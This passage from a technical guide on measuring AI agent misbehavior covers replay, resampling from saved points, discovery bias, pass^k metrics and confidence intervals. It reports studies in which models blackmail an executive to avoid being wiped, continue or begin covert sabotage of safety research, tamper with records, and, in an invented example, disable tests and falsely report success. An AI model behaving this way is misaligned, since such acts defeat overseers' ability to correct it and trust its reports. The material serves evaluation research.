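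That problem arises when the tools run live. Someone replaying a single recorded run can return the stored tool results and send each request with its original seed, so the speed of the tools should no longer matter. *StateGuard* (2026) uses this idea to create training data for data-analysis agents. It reproduces every call before a chosen point exactly, replaces the original action at that point with a prepared one, and runs the rest live, so chance still affects everything after the change.

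### Why users of hosted models usually cannot do it

Most outside testers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and control few of the items on this list. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised no more than Google Cloud does. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that each response includes a code for the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the code both match. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has since deprecated the setting in one interface and left it out of another. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports a temperature setting.

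The tester's record may also be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, users receive a summary of the model's reasoning or an empty field, and must send the reasoning blocks back unmodified. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the server also rejects a request that edits an earlier message and then includes a reasoning block from a later turn. A tester can therefore resend a conversation unchanged and sample a new continuation, but can't change an early instruction and keep the reasoning that followed it.

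Companies also withdraw their products. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of November 30, 2026 for Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, and December 1 for several older image models. Once a company shuts down a model, outsiders can no longer reproduce its failures, either exactly or statistically.

### When a failure does not come back

Without exact replay, a tester can only run the scenario again and wait for the behavior. If its true rate is 5%, the probability that it stays absent from 20 fresh runs is

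0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A developer who closes a bug report after 20 good runs would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs about 36% of the time. Twenty good runs are certain if the failure rate is zero, so they favor zero over 5% by less than three to one. They are much stronger evidence against high rates, since a behavior with a 20% rate would be absent from all 20 runs only about 1% of the time.

The original failure remains evidence even if new runs don't reproduce it. If the record is genuine and the judge scored it correctly, the behavior's rate was above zero under the original conditions. The behavior may be absent from the new runs by chance, because the company has updated the model, or because an unrecorded condition has changed.

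Whether a failure recurs also depends on how narrowly the tester defines it. A false claim that all tests passed will recur more often than a false claim that one specific test passed. *MiRL* (2026), a method for training command-line agents not to repeat recorded misbehavior, avoids waiting for a particular misbehavior to recur because long runs vary so much that waiting would take a great deal of computing. Testers should define the failure before the fresh runs, since otherwise they could pick whichever definition happens to match.

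### Restarting from a saved point

Instead of waiting for a failure to happen again from the start, a tester can restart the agent partway through a bad run. The tester restores the text and the environment as they were after step k, lets the agent continue many times, and counts how often the behavior follows. This estimates

v(k) = P(behavior | the first k steps)

v(0) is the scenario's elicitation probability, and v is 1 once the behavior has occurred. Until then, the value before each step is the probability-weighted average of the values after every possible next step. A large rise therefore means that the step taken made the behavior much more likely than the average possible step would have.

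Suppose an agent fails to repair a program, switches off some of the tests, and reports that all tests pass. The tester restarts it 100 times from each of five points in the run. The numbers are invented.

| Restart point | False reports in 100 runs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 4 | |
| After the first test results | 5 | +1 |
| After a failed repair | 17 | +12 |
| After writing a plan to skip the failing tests | 71 | +54 |
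| After switching those tests off | 93 | +22 |

The difference between 4 and 5 could easily be chance, but the jump from 17 to 71 is unlikely to be. The failed repair raised the risk, and the plan made the false report likely. Even with the plan, the agent reported honestly in 29 of 100 runs. A developer could look for a way to prevent such plans, or change what the agent does after a failed repair.

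In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to single sentences of a model's reasoning. In their scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

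They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote something different in its place. The measure, called KL divergence, is zero if the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of outcome a without the sentence, and Q(a) is its share with the sentence. By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. But a removed idea often reappears a few sentences later, which hides the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the trace. Plans to blackmail then had the clearest effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

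This is evidence that such statements do not cause the blackmail, at least in this scenario. Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

Some failures have no single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. They picked 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and moved longer and longer parts of each into a prompt without the hint. The probability of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences.

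The replacement text should come from the model itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other models, the blackmail rate hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or overrode text that did not fit their own reasoning.

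Agents are harder to restart than reasoning traces because their files and programs have to be restored too. *MiRL* keeps only the recorded steps, since a snapshot of the environment at every step would take too much storage. Rerunning the recorded commands may not recreate the original state, because their output can vary.

Restarting a run partway through also requires many continuations. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) branches programming agents' runs at selected turns. In one run, an agent made a typo in an error message at turn 6 and failed the task. In the branch, it made a similar edit without the typo and passed. The typo explains the difference here, but in less obvious cases, one original run and one branch would not be enough to tell whether a bad step or later bad luck caused the failure.

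Comparing the two branches step by step is rarely useful. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. By the next step, the original run and the rerun were on quite different web pages, and they chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. A tester therefore has to compare how often each branch ends in the misbehavior.

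### The rate after a bad beginning

In the example above, the agent makes a false report in 4% of runs from the start and in 71% of runs after writing the plan. Neither number is wrong, but they answer different questions. If B is a bad beginning and M is misbehavior, then

P(M) = P(B) · P(M | B) + P(not B) · P(M | not B)

A test that supplies the bad beginning estimates P(M | B). It gives no information about P(B), which may be tiny.

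In April 2026, UK AISI measured both kinds of rate in models acting as research agents inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by any of four Anthropic models across 297 scenarios. A judge model flagged some runs, but manual review attributed these flags to judge errors. For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic sabotage attempts. UK AISI cut these off at various points and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could then correct the problem or actively continue the sabotage.

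| Model | Spontaneous sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

The 7% figure is how often Mythos Preview continues sabotage that has already begun, not how often it sabotages research. If it began sabotage in one run out of 10,000 and continued in 7% of those, it would complete sabotage in 7 runs per million. Even this calculation is doubtful because another model wrote the beginnings. A model that starts sabotage by itself may be much more likely to continue than one that finds sabotage in its history. Foreign text had weak effects in Macar and colleagues' experiments, which is another reason to expect a difference.

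The continuation rate is still useful where several models share work and one may take over a task after another has begun to misbehave. UK AISI also suggests that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the scenarios don't cover, but says this relationship remains unclear.

The institute also reports that when the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the attempt, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The rate is worrying, but it applies only to these cases, which are a small part of the test.

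### Discovery bias

Testers usually study a scenario because it has already produced a failure. Discovery bias is the overestimate that results when they use the same runs both to choose the scenario and to estimate its failure rate.

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 20 times each, and the agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving in every run. On average, the agent will misbehave once per scenario. But there is an 80% chance that it will misbehave four or more times in at least one scenario, which looks like a rate of 20% or higher. The tester naturally investigates that scenario, but the agent will misbehave in only about 5% of fresh runs.

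Stopping at the first failure causes the same problem. If a tester repeats a scenario until the agent misbehaves on run N and reports a rate of 1/N, the average estimate is

E[1/N] = p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate p of 5%, this is about 16%, more than three times too high.

The remedy is to estimate the rate only from new runs, excluding those that led to the discovery. Macar and colleagues did this in a study of how a model screens job applicants. They first ran every prompt 100 times and selected eight for which the model's answers varied. They then generated 500 new responses for each combination of résumé and applicant name.

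Fresh runs correct the estimated misbehavior rate only for the chosen scenario, which may still be atypical. In the UK AISI incident, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That challenge drew attention because agents had misbehaved in it, so 8% is not an estimate for cybersecurity tests in general. It also doesn't describe any one model, since 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

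*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues for repeated sampling, contains a clear example of this bias. Joshi and colleagues chose a prompt whose temperature-zero answer was safe but which gave 3 harmful answers in 16 samples. From these samples they estimated a harmful rate of 19% and a chance of over 95% that 16 samples contain at least one harmful answer. They say they picked the case as an illustration. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 56%, and about 4% of such prompts would still give three or more in 16 samples. Only new samples from the same prompt could show whether its true rate is closer to 19% or 5%.

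### The dispute over deterministic testing

Thinking Machines Lab calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and presents batch-invariant inference as a way to achieve it. In practice, batch-invariant inference is most useful for debugging. The vLLM project recommends its batch-invariant mode for finding faults in serving software and models, because a developer who changes one component can then attribute any difference in output to that change.

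Joshi and colleagues object that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that a single fixed answer hides the rest. For an agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs, a single fixed run shows either 0% or 100%. If q is the chance that one sampled answer is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 1% and 16 samples, this is about 15%, although the most probable answer may be perfectly safe.

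Their safety figures are less convincing than this argument. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, they report harmful answers on 3% of attack prompts at temperature zero, but on 28% when they sample eight answers per prompt and count the prompt if any answer is harmful. Most of that gap could come from taking eight samples instead of one. If every prompt had a 3% chance of a harmful answer per sample, 22% of prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in eight samples. Taken at face value, the 28% figure is compatible with an average single-sample rate anywhere between 4% and 28%, so temperature zero may have understated the risk slightly or severely. The caption also refers to "our simulations", so it is unclear to what extent the figures come from real model outputs.

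The larger problem with the objection is that Joshi and colleagues mostly equate deterministic inference with temperature zero. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that a deterministic server can also give diverse responses through seeded sampling, one for each seed. A tester who runs a scenario with 200 seeds and finds misbehavior in 10 runs can estimate a rate of 5% and replay any of the 10, provided the tools and other inputs are fixed too. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend fixed seeds for evaluations and accept exact replay for regression tests and forensic work.

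Their warning does apply to careless use of deterministic inference. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another, so testers who forget to change it may get the same run every time, just as they might on a quiet server at temperature zero.

Rerunning a fixed seed is a poor way to check a repair. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, including the run with seed 7. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt and runs seed 7 again. The new sentence changes the token probabilities, so the run soon takes a different path. Even if the sentence did nothing to reduce the misbehavior rate, the rerun would show no misbehavior about 95% of the time. To find out whether the repair worked, the developer has to compare the rates with and without the new sentence over many seeds.

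## Metrics over repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

After running an agent many times on many tasks, a tester usually reports the average success rate. The average doesn't show whether a second attempt would help after a failure, or whether a user can count on the agent to succeed every time. Two metrics cover these questions:

- pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
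- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability s and its runs are independent, the values for that task are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

pass^k = sᵏ

For k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, often written pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless s is 0 or 1.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a single success is enough because a programmer can have a model write 100 solutions, test them all automatically and keep one that passes. Milletarì and Kundu credit Mark Chen and colleagues with its unbiased estimator, published in 2021. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time, such as issuing an airline refund, where it isn't possible to make several attempts and keep the best.

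### Estimating the metrics from a few runs

Suppose an agent has attempted one task m times and succeeded c times. Unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share that contain only failures.

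Ten runs can form 252 different groups of five. If nine of the runs succeed, half of the groups (126) leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.50. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut, called the plug-in estimate, amounts to drawing runs with replacement. The same successful run can then count more than once in a group of five, although it is only one observation of success.

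The answer 0.59 would be correct if the agent's true success rate were 90%, but nine successes in ten runs don't establish that. Suppose the true rate is 90% and a tester repeats the ten-run test many times. Some tests will have ten successes and others eight or fewer. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power increases the estimate more in the lucky tests than it decreases it in the unlucky ones, so the plug-in estimates average 0.65. The unbiased estimates average 0.59, the correct value.

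An unbiased estimate can still be far off. For ten, nine and eight successes in ten runs, the estimates of pass^5 are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.22. The standard deviation of the estimate for this agent is 0.33 on a single task and 0.03 when averaged over 100 such tasks. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that if all ten runs succeed, the usual calculation gives a standard error of zero. Yet an agent with a 90% success rate gets ten out of ten 35% of the time.

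### Equal averages, different agents

With several tasks, the tester has to compute the metric for each task, then average the values. Results in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) show how much this matters. *AgentLens* tested a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios, which combined 16 programming tasks with two simulated users, one of them mildly rude.

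| Runs passed out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The agent passed 72.5% of all runs. It passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, so the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 46.9%. It passed all but one scenario at least once, so pass@5 is 96.9%. The plug-in estimate for each scenario would give a pass^5 of 52.1%. Raising the overall average of 72.5% to the fifth power would give only 20.0%, because it assumes the agent has the same chance of passing every scenario.

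Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have very different values of pass^k. In the table below, the first agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | 90% chance on every task | Perfect on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

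For an agent with average success rate μ, pass^k lies between μᵏ and μ. It equals μᵏ when every task has the same success probability, and μ when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. Where an agent falls in this range shows how much of its failure is intermittent.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks and report both metrics for two of the agents. The table compares these results with those of a hypothetical agent that has the same average success rate but is equally likely to succeed on every task.

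| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Equal chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Equal chance on every task | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both real agents are far from the equal-chance case, so a large share of their failures are on tasks they rarely or never solve. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 measures intermittent failure, because it is the probability that five runs of a randomly chosen task include both a success and a failure. It is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2.

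Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one. Both bounds depend on k, so with more than five attempts, pass@k could be higher than in the table and pass^k could be lower.

### From success to misbehavior

To apply these metrics to misbehavior, a tester counts a run as a success if the judge finds no misbehavior in it. One minus pass^k is then the probability of at least one bad run in k. With b bad runs out of m, the unbiased estimate for a scenario is

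1 − C(m − b, k) / C(m, k)

If an agent misbehaves in 2 of 50 runs, the estimated probability of at least one bad run in ten is 36%. The plug-in estimate, 1 − 0.96¹⁰, is 34%. Because the plug-in method overestimates pass^k on average, it underestimates the risk of misbehavior, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

pass@k is less useful here. It would be the probability that at least one run in k is clean, and a clean run doesn't undo the damage from a bad one.

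k represents how many times the situation will recur. An agent that prepares a weekly payroll does so 52 times a year, while a popular customer service agent may get the same complaint thousands of times. The table shows the probability of at least one bad run for an agent with a fixed misbehavior rate in a scenario.

| Misbehavior rate | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
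| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A rate of 1% may be tolerable for a task that someone runs once and checks by hand. In the payroll example, it means a 41% chance of at least one bad run within a year.

The chance of at least one failure also depends on whether the same scenario recurs or new ones keep arriving. Over 100 runs of one random scenario, the uniform agent described earlier, which has a 1% chance of misbehaving in any scenario, has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once. The concentrated agent, whose failures all fall in 1% of scenarios, has a 1% chance. But if 100 users each bring a different random scenario, the chance is 63% for both agents. Because pass^k describes repeated runs of the same task, a low value of one minus pass^k can lead a company whose users bring many different tasks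 to underestimate its risk.

All these calculations assume independent runs. An agent that keeps notes between runs may repeat an earlier mistake, and a broken tool may affect every run in one afternoon. Either can make bad runs cluster. At a given misbehavior rate, clustering usually makes a period with no bad runs more likely, but periods that do have bad runs tend to have more of them.

### What the metrics leave out

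The estimators only work if k is no larger than the number of runs. Ten runs contain no group of 20, so estimating pass^20 from them requires a model of how success probabilities vary between tasks. If k equals the number of runs, the pass^k estimate is still crude, because each task counts as 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

The metrics also don't measure severity. An agent that sends a rude email in one run out of 100 has the same pass^k as one that deletes a customer database equally often.

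pass^k barely distinguishes consistent failure from erratic failure. A task that the agent always fails contributes 0 to pass^5, and a task it completes 30% of the time contributes about 0.002. The difference matters because a developer can reproduce the consistent failure at will, and users soon learn to avoid that task.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate consistency from ability by dividing pass^k by pass@1. This ratio is the probability that the next k − 1 runs of a task also succeed if the first one did. With k = 8, it is 0.48 for the agent that has a 90% chance on every task, and 1 for the agent that is perfect on 90% of tasks. The ratio barely reflects the tasks an agent usually fails, because they contribute almost nothing to pass^k or pass@1.

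### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model had a temperature setting.

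They distinguish three kinds of consistency:

- Outcome consistency is the average of (2s − 1)² over tasks, where s is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.
- Trajectory consistency measures whether the agent takes the same types of action in each run, and whether it takes them in the same order.
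- Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and other resource use vary.

Outcome consistency was low for all models. The agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, far less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely rose on GAIA. Models' confidence estimates have improved, but their consistency hardly has.

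The project's results page, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows that consistency and accuracy are only loosely linked. One agent succeeds in 78.5% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.50. With five runs per task, an agent with a 78.5% chance of success on every task would average 0.46, so this agent's failures are spread across many tasks. Another agent succeeds in only 32.1% of runs but has a consistency of 0.69, well above the 0.30 expected if its chance of success were the same on every task, which means it mostly fails the same tasks each time.

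Agents may have become more dependable even if their consistency score is flat. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, while its pass^k rises slightly. The finding also rests on two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Rabanser and colleagues note that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

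Scores on τ-bench and its successors are more favorable. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that in the benchmark's early days, agents with a pass@1 of 60% could fall to 25% over repeated trials. Leading models now routinely exceed 80% pass@1 on the older tasks. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released the maintained successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. The new version corrects many of the old tasks and adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the right procedures among 698 documents.

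Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports repeated-run results for this domain:

| Best model | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass^4 divided by pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 0.55 |

The last column shows that consistency on solvable tasks improved along with average performance. The comparison is imperfect because the later tests used a standardized search setup that let the model choose among several tools. Artificial Analysis' undated results page, *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, lists higher scores, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, but gives only averages. A model with that average could have a pass^4 between 7% and 51%.

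Current models can also differ much more on pass^k than on average success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on average success but 30 points behind on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, and on more than three quarters of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer.

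The pass^20 figures may be slightly too high. With 20 runs per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model solved all 20 times. But 17.60% of 507 tasks is not a whole number, which suggests that Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate.

Milletarì and Kundu also trained Qwen3.8-27B further on similar tasks, which raised its pass@1 to 60.8%. Its pass^k rose too, but its pass@20 barely changed. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, which pass@1 alone would not have shown.

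### Severity as a separate score

Rabanser and colleagues deal with severity by having a model judge whether each run violated a rule and how serious the violation was. The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. On τ-bench, the rules included checking a customer's identity and not making unauthorized changes. The newest models broke them much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for all models.

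Weighting by severity doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one with a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. For the same reason, a tester who uses pass^k for misbehavior would do better to compute it separately for each level of severity.

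### Changed wording and broken tools

Situations rarely recur exactly in practice, because users phrase the same request differently and tools sometimes fail. A pass^k measured on exact repetitions therefore tends to overstate how reliable an agent will be in use. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* measures pass^k while varying both the wording of requests and the rate of tool failures.

The first is the wording of the request. At the light level, Gupta replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the conditions. At the medium level, Gupta added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the task. An agent passed if it reached the required end state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, regardless of the steps it took.

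The second condition is tool reliability. Gupta injected faults such as timeouts, rate-limit errors, and incomplete responses into about a fifth of tool calls.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models ran in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures before it tries again. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at the medium level. Tool faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 points in ReAct and 10 points in Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so reflection didn't help here.

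Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults at a rate of 20% and found that most of their models coped well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models. Their results are better evidence about current agents because they tested more models, and newer ones. In both studies, seemingly harmless changes of wording could turn success into failure, so a tester who repeats a single prompt will miss some of the variation that users encounter.

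Gupta used only two runs per configuration, too few to say much about consistency on any one task. With ReAct and no injected faults, 87.5% of the travel runs succeeded, and both runs succeeded in 75.0% of pairs. Both figures can be true only if no pair failed twice. Every failed travel run therefore had a successful partner on the same task, so all these failures were intermittent, which the average alone would not show.

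## Estimating a misbehavior rate from a limited number of runs

If an agent misbehaves in 1 of 20 runs, the obvious estimate of its misbehavior rate is 5%, but very different rates could have produced that count. An agent with a true rate of 1% has at least one bad run in 20 about 18% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 15% has at most one about equally often. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates. A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

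### The binomial model

Suppose every run has the same probability R of misbehavior and no run influences another. The number of bad runs X in n runs then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · Rˣ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ˣ

This also holds if scenarios differ, as long as the tester draws a new scenario at random for every run. R is then the average rate over scenarios.

Many textbooks approximate this distribution with a symmetric bell curve, the normal distribution. With an observed rate p̂ = x/n, the 95% interval is

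p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The approximation works well if the test has at least about ten bad runs and ten good ones. When the rate is near zero, the binomial distribution is lopsided because a count can't be negative, so a symmetric interval no longer fits. For 1 bad run in 20, the formula gives a range from −5% to 15%. For 0 in 20, it gives 0% to 0%, because it calculates the spread from the observed rate, and a rate of zero produces a spread of zero. But 20 good runs don't prove that the agent never misbehaves.

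When misbehavior is rare, a test often finds no failures. An agent with a true rate of 1% has no failures in 37% of 100-run tests, and the interval is then 0% to 0%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 63% of all 100-run tests of this agent.

### The Wilson interval and the rule of three

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It checks every possible rate R and keeps those for which the observed rate is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The standard error comes from R itself, so it doesn't vanish when the observed rate is zero:

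|p̂ − R| ≤ z · √(R(1 − R) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no bad runs, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 runs, the upper end is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%.

There is a quicker way to get an upper limit from a test without failures. The probability of no bad runs in n is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

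R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

For 20 runs with no failures, the one-sided limit of 13.9% is lower than Wilson's 16% mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between both ends. One failure raises the one-sided limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. With 300 runs, one failure therefore raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

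Wilson intervals are also approximate, and for very low rates they can miss the true rate too often. If the true rate is 0.8%, 15% of 20-run tests contain at least one bad run. One bad run is enough to put the lower end of the interval at 0.9%, so the intervals from all of these tests exclude the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 1 bad run in 20, it extends from 0.1% to 25%, compared with 0.9% to 24% for Wilson. A tester who wants to be sure that an agent is safe enough should care more about the upper end, where the two methods nearly agree.

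### Covert sabotage in 20 runs per model

Lynch and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their estimates of how often models misbehave. In one of their scenarios, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project is about to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, but the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the training data with zeros, so the training job ran without its intended effect. The agent reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

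To measure how often this happens, an automated auditor called Petri ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. GPT-5.5 judged each completed transcript and assigned it to one category. In covert sabotage, the model secretly changed the work while presenting it as legitimate. In a disclosed intervention, the model blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team.

The table shows some of the counts, with intervals from both formulas. The last row comes from the fraud scenario, where the judge checked for tampering with company records.

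| Model and behavior | Bad runs | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, covert sabotage | 11 of 20 | 33% to 77% | 34% to 74% |
| Kimi K2.6, covert sabotage | 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| Each of the other ten models, covert sabotage | 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| DeepSeek V4, record tampering | 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The two methods nearly agree for rates near 50% but differ greatly near 0% and 100%. Gemini's interval is wide, but even its lower end is far above zero, so the sabotage was clearly not a fluke in this scenario. Lynch and colleagues' published error bars for this scenario count both covert and disclosed interventions. Gemini made one or the other in 19 of 20 runs, which gives a range of 76% to 99%.

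Lynch and colleagues caution that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but are too few to rank models by rate. For example, they name Grok 4.3 as the model with the lowest overall intervention rate, at 3 of 20, but also report 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7. The confidence intervals are 5% to 36% for Grok and 3% to 30% for Claude, so the data don't show which model intervenes less. A power calculation can estimate how many runs a comparison needs.

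More runs would not remove the bias that comes from tuning a scenario to particular models. The researchers tuned the sabotage scenario mainly to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so running it 2,000 times on each model would give precise rates for a scenario that might suit Gemini's weaknesses better than Grok's. Discovery bias would also make Gemini's rate too high if the 20 runs included any that led the researchers to choose the scenario.

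### Why 200 clean runs do not clear ten models

Ten models showed no covert sabotage in a total of 200 runs. By the rule of three, the rate seems to be below 3/200, or 1.5%. But that limit applies to the average of the ten models' rates, and any one model's rate could be well above it.

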